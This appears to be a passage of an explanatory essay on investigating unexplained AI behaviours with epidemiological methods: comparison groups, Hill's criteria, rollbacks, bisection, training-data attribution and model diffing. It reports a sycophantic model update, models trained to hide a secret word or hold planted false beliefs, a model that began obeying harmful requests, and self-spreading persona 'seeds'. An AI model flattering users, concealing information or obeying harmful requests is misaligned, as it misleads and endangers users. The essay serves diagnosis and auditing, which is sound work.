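The most useful comparison would be between how often the persona appears in conversations with people who have seen a seed and with similar people who haven't, on the same snapshot and over the same period. If the rates are equal, the seeds have no effect, and the cause is probably the model or something else both groups share. If the persona is more common among people who used a seed, the investigator still has to find out whether the seed supplied the persona or only triggered it.

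Arbitrary details can help investigators study this spread. An investigator could write several seeds, each with its own invented name and meaningless sequence of symbols, and give them to simulated users who talk to one fixed snapshot of the model. Other simulated users would get equally mystical text with no persona in it. The investigator would then ask each resulting persona to write a new seed, paste that seed into a fresh chat, and repeat.

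| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Common source in the model | Personas appear equally often with and without a seed |
| Seed as trigger | Seeds produce more personas, but the invented details soon disappear |
| Seed as carrier | Seeds produce more personas, and each keeps its own details from chat to chat |

This would test only the models' part in the chain. To test whether people pass the seeds on, investigators could expose volunteers to them, but Lopez was unsure whether that would be ethical. Investigators could instead search old posts for a rare detail and check whether it appeared first in one person's seed and later in the chats of people who had read that seed.

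Testing for spread through training data requires a different comparison. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral texts written after April 2025 and one without, and putting neutral questions to models that predate the boom. Both were meant to test whether the personas' reports of an "ache" between chats reflect something real, but they would work just as well for studying spread. If only the model trained on the spiral texts produces the personas, the texts can pass them on, but if both models produce them equally often, the personas have an older source.

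## Confirming the source

Training two copies of a model, one with the spiral texts and one without, would be an experiment. But most evidence in an outbreak comes from observation, so investigators have to judge when an association is strong enough to call a cause. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who helped link smoking to lung cancer, discussed this problem in *The environment and disease* (1965). For Hill, the decisive question was whether changing the suspected cause would make the illness more or less common.

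### Timing, dose and consistency

Hill listed nine considerations and did not intend them as a rigid checklist. Timing, dose and experiment are the most useful for language models.

Timing can rule out a suspected source. If Alder was already calling people "captain" in February, a snapshot released on 3 March didn't start the habit, though it may have made it more common.

If the suspected source is the cause, a higher dose of it should produce more cases. For a language model, the dose might be the number of suspect examples in the training data or the weight given to a reward. Finding more cases at higher doses supports the suspicion, but the source may still be the cause even if the number of cases stays flat. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set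 of mostly unrelated questions were harmful. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced a slightly higher rate. An investigator who halved the suspect data and saw no improvement might therefore wrongly conclude that the data wasn't the cause.

Hill also gave weight to consistency, meaning that different people find the same association in different places and samples. Consistency across AI products is weak evidence, because Alder, Birch and Cedar may share training data, which would make them more like one sample examined three times. Inconsistency is also weak evidence against a cause, because Paulo and colleagues found that the examples with the most influence on one model were often not the most influential in another. The same ratings could therefore cause the habit in Alder and leave Birch unaffected.

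### Four experiments

Investigators can answer Hill's question directly by changing the exposure themselves. This table ranks four ways to do this from cheapest to most expensive, based on rough guesses of their costs.

| Test | What it isolates | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay saved prompts on the old and new snapshots | The change of snapshot, if everything else stays the same | Hours | Missing memories or search results can hide the behaviour |
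| Remove one change at a time | A line of the system prompt, a setting or a piece of code | Hours or days | Two changes may act only together |
| Roll back for a random share of users | The effect of the update in real use | Days, while other users keep the faulty version | Old memories may carry the behaviour into the restored version |
| Retrain without the suspected data or reward | One ingredient of the training | Days to months | Other data may teach the same habit, and training runs vary by chance |

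The random rollback gives the best evidence about what an update did to users. Only retraining can directly test whether a particular dataset or reward was responsible.

Alder's company should run every saved prompt many times on both snapshots, rather than replay it once on the old snapshot and compare the result with the answer that drew the complaint. Every prompt saved from a complaint produced "captain" at least once, because that is why somebody complained. If both snapshots produce the word 2% of the time on these prompts, replaying each prompt once on the old snapshot will produce it in only about one answer in 50, and the new snapshot will wrongly appear to be the source. The company should also cut each saved conversation before the first "captain", since either snapshot may copy a word that is already there.

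Removing changes one at a time works well for instructions. Anthropic tested lines of Claude Code's system prompt this way, and OpenAI published a command that lets anyone start Codex without the instruction against goblins. The command deletes every line that contains "goblins", so it also removes anything else on those lines.

When there are many changes, engineers use bisection. They test the version halfway through the list, keep the half that contains the fault, and repeat. This finds one bad change among 64 in six tests. Each test needs many responses because the output is partly random. If a faulty version says "captain" in 1% of responses and a good one never does, a test of 500 responses will miss the fault less than 1% of the time.

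Both methods can fail when two changes interact. They can also fail when either change would be enough by itself.

| How the two changes work | Remove one from the new version | Add one to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| They act only together | The behaviour stops, whichever one goes | Nothing happens |
| Either is enough alone | Nothing happens | The behaviour starts, whichever one arrives |

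An investigator who only removes changes would blame both changes in the top row and neither in the bottom row. Adding changes as well as removing them avoids this, and with two suspected changes it takes only four versions: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update may belong in the top row, because each of its changes had looked harmless on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI named would require eight versions of the model, some of which would need their own training runs.

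A random rollback can detect the combined effect of a whole update, even if nobody knows which parts interacted. Suppose Alder's company gives the old snapshot to 5,000 randomly chosen users and keeps 5,000 others on the new one, and after a week 6 users in the first group and 30 in the second have seen "captain". Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 trials. The company should assign snapshots by user rather than by response, because a conversation that switches between snapshots will carry words from one into the other's answers.

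A randomised comparison is of little use unless it measures the behaviour in question. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small group of users before launch, but wrote that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The company could have measured the update's effect without lengthening its day-long rollback by restoring the old version to users in random order and counting flattering responses as it did so. When a behaviour is dangerous, a company shouldn't keep users on the faulty version for an experiment. It can revert everyone and replay saved prompts in private.

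Retraining needs its own comparison group, because removing any data may change a model and two runs on the same data can differ. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each version of the dataset. Removing the 20% of examples they judged most influential lowered the rate of harmful answers from about 45% to 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it.

The goblin investigation has no published test of this kind. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which changed the prompts people used but not how GPT-5.4 had been trained. If a later model mentions goblins less often, that alone won't show whether removing the reward or filtering the data was responsible.

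### Tracing a habit to training examples

Investigators have to find the suspect data before they can retrain without it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, is one of the stronger demonstrations of how to do this. It used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate snapshots. After preference training, the model began to obey some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The snapshot from just before that training refused them.

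The researchers traced the change in five steps:

1. They collected 150 requests that the earlier snapshot refused and the later one obeyed.
2. They fed both answers to the earlier snapshot and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The average difference between the two sets gave them a "direction" for the behaviour.
3. They did the same for each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
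4. They ranked the pairs by how closely their direction matched the behaviour's.
5. They changed the highest-ranked data, retrained the model and tested it on 120 new requests.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from 4 of the 20 AI models that wrote the answers | 84% |

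Excluding retraining, ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method that uses gradients and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. The result is persuasive because the behaviour fell when Goodfire changed the data, and because many of the top-ranked pairs rewarded obedience to harmful requests. Still, over a third of the behaviour remained after the company removed 8% of the data.

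Other habits are much harder to trace. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours of a related model, OLMo 3 7B, using a scaled-down version of its training with 25,000 examples. They tried several methods of ranking the examples by how responsible they seemed for each behaviour, but removing the top 10% or 25% was generally no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet the model kept using such phrases after they removed the 10% that seemed most responsible. The model also used bold just as often after they deleted the bold formatting from the training examples.

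The exception was refusal, the same kind of behaviour that Goodfire studied. Training on coding problems alone brought out the other six behaviours to some degree, but did not increase refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that those six were already present in the base model as part of a general assistant persona, which almost any assistant training would bring out. This explanation is tentative because their training was a small imitation of the real process. But it gives investigators a good reason not to rule out a dataset just because a habit survives its removal, since the dataset may have been sufficient to bring out the habit without being necessary.

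Companies and researchers who would prefer to skip retraining can use influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if developers retrained it without a given example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this method on small models. They trained models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew where the models had learned it. The examples with high scores were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites studies in which such estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect an example, but confirming that the example caused the behaviour still requires retraining the model without it.

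Companies use these methods on their own products. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic traced some of Claude's invented details to datasets containing fictional stories about misaligned AI.

### Comparing two snapshots from the inside

If investigators have the old and new weights but not the training data, they can compare the internals of the two models, a method called model diffing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had given each model extra training for a known purpose, such as teaching it false facts about baking or making it hide a secret word.

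Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model before and after the extra training, and averaged the difference in activations at the first few tokens. They translated this average difference into words. They also added it to the altered model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerated whatever it had learned. An AI agent received the translated words and the exaggerated text, could ask the models five questions, and had to guess the aim of the training.

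With the clues, the agent identified the broad aim for 30 of the 33 models (91%). An agent without them did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, and the clues alone revealed it.

A company's real update would probably be harder to identify. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during training, the agents usually failed to identify even the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to narrow training, whereas a general update to Alder would contain many datasets with different aims.

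In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that two snapshots gave to every possible next token, and listed the tokens whose scores rose most often. This outperformed the earlier method even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as special text. When they tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model that researchers had trained to hold 52 hidden false beliefs, the list contained words related to about a third of them, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes get better scores if they include chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues already knew the beliefs, and an investigator who didn't might not know what to make of "decimal" or "math".

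For Alder, "captain" near the top of such a list would suggest that the new snapshot favours the word. The words near it could hint at the origin. "Ship" and "treasure" would point towards the pirate forum, and "buddy" and "pal" towards the friendliness ratings. This would be only a lead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that it can be difficult to attribute an internal feature of a retrained model to the retraining.

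Investigators may also want to compare models from different companies. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) developed a method for comparing models with different designs. They found, for instance, that a Qwen model had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that a Llama model lacked. In tests on artificial data, the method found more of the real differences than earlier methods but also raised more false alarms. They suggest that model diffing might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but nobody has published a test of this.

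### Who can run which test

All of these tests need access that most people don't have. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how quickly outsiders can lose the little access they have. In September 2025, Facchini tested how four models chose which startups to fund. A year later, the companies had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth had kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Companies promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but they gave less than promised in both cases Facchini could check.

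| Test | The company | Outside researchers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, if it kept the old snapshot | Only while the company offers both snapshots, or with open weights | Only on the versions they can still select |
| Remove one change | Yes, at every layer | Only for instructions and settings they can see and control | Their own settings, memories and custom instructions |
| Random rollback | Yes | No | No |
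| Retrain | Yes | Only on open models with published data | No |
| Compare snapshots internally | Yes | Only with open weights | No |

When the system prompt is hidden, outside investigators can't remove an instruction from it to test whether that instruction caused the change. They also can't see private conversations, so they can write test prompts but can't check whether these resemble the prompts that produced the cases. Users could donate their conversations, though a donated collection would have the same biases as a collection of complaints.

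A user can run one decent experiment alone. Someone who suspects the memory feature could toss a coin before each new chat to decide whether to turn it on, then count the "captains" in each group of chats. Doctors use similar trials to find out whether a drug works for a particular patient. A habit that appears in one response in a thousand would take far too many chats for one user to study, but a group of users could pool their results.

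Even a company can't run the tests if it has thrown away the evidence. For a later investigation, it would need to keep:

- every snapshot it has served, with the software needed to run it
- dated copies of every system prompt, safety filter and harness version
- the date and share of traffic for each rollout, including internal experiments
- for each response, the time, snapshot, prompt version, settings and server
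- a random sample of full conversations, including memories and any web pages the model read
- the datasets and rewards used at each stage of training, and a copy of the model from before and after each stage.

Facchini proposes that companies attach a version record to every response, which would help outsiders most. A user's screenshot could then show which snapshot had answered, without revealing the weights or the prompt. The sample of conversations is the hardest item to justify, because people tell chatbots private things. A company could ask for consent and delete the sample after a fixed period, but asking for consent would make the sample less representative, and deleting it would limit how far back an investigation could go.

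### Whether this is just debugging

A software engineer could object that this is ordinary debugging with medical names. Engineers already replay failing inputs, search the change log, switch features off and release updates to a few users first. They also have tools for comparing versions of a model. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes one for text classifiers. Over three updates, the tool found 16 changes for the worse, 11 serious enough to block a release. The results also showed that a model's behaviour can get worse while its overall score holds steady.

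The engineer could add that disease terms such as "outbreak" are misleading because they suggest contagion. The Grok and Claude faults came from instructions, code and servers, and nothing passed from one model to another. Talk of infection may lead people to look for spread when they should be checking recent updates.

This objection is right about a fault inside one company with good records. xAI and Anthropic found their faults by working through code and instructions, without needing an epidemiologist. A company that can list what changed on the day the trouble began should start with that list.

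Debugging starts from a known system and a change log, which outsiders don't have. An outsider who wants to know why Alder, Birch and Cedar all say "captain" can't search three companies' code. They have only complaints, dates and whatever they can learn from using the products, so they need a case definition, a denominator and a fair comparison group. Epidemiologists developed these tools to study populations they couldn't inspect from the inside, and the tools can be used without assuming that the problem is contagious.

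Change logs are also less helpful when the fault is in the training data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* compares such data to a program that nobody can simply read and debug. Goodfire sells a tool for debugging training data, so it has an interest in the claim, but OpenAI had the same difficulty with its goblins. To test the tool, Goodfire planted goblins in a dataset until the trained model mentioned them in about half of its responses, then found the responsible data and removed the effect. Goodfire could only partly reduce a fault it hadn't planted, a tendency to invent web links.

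Companies need to count cases too. Anthropic couldn't at first tell the Claude Code complaints from normal variation, and engineers can't search for a bug until someone has established that there is one. Counting cases after a fix also shows whether a second fault remains. Outsiders can use the same methods to narrow down the possible causes, but unless the model is open, they will usually need the company to run the experiment that confirms the source.
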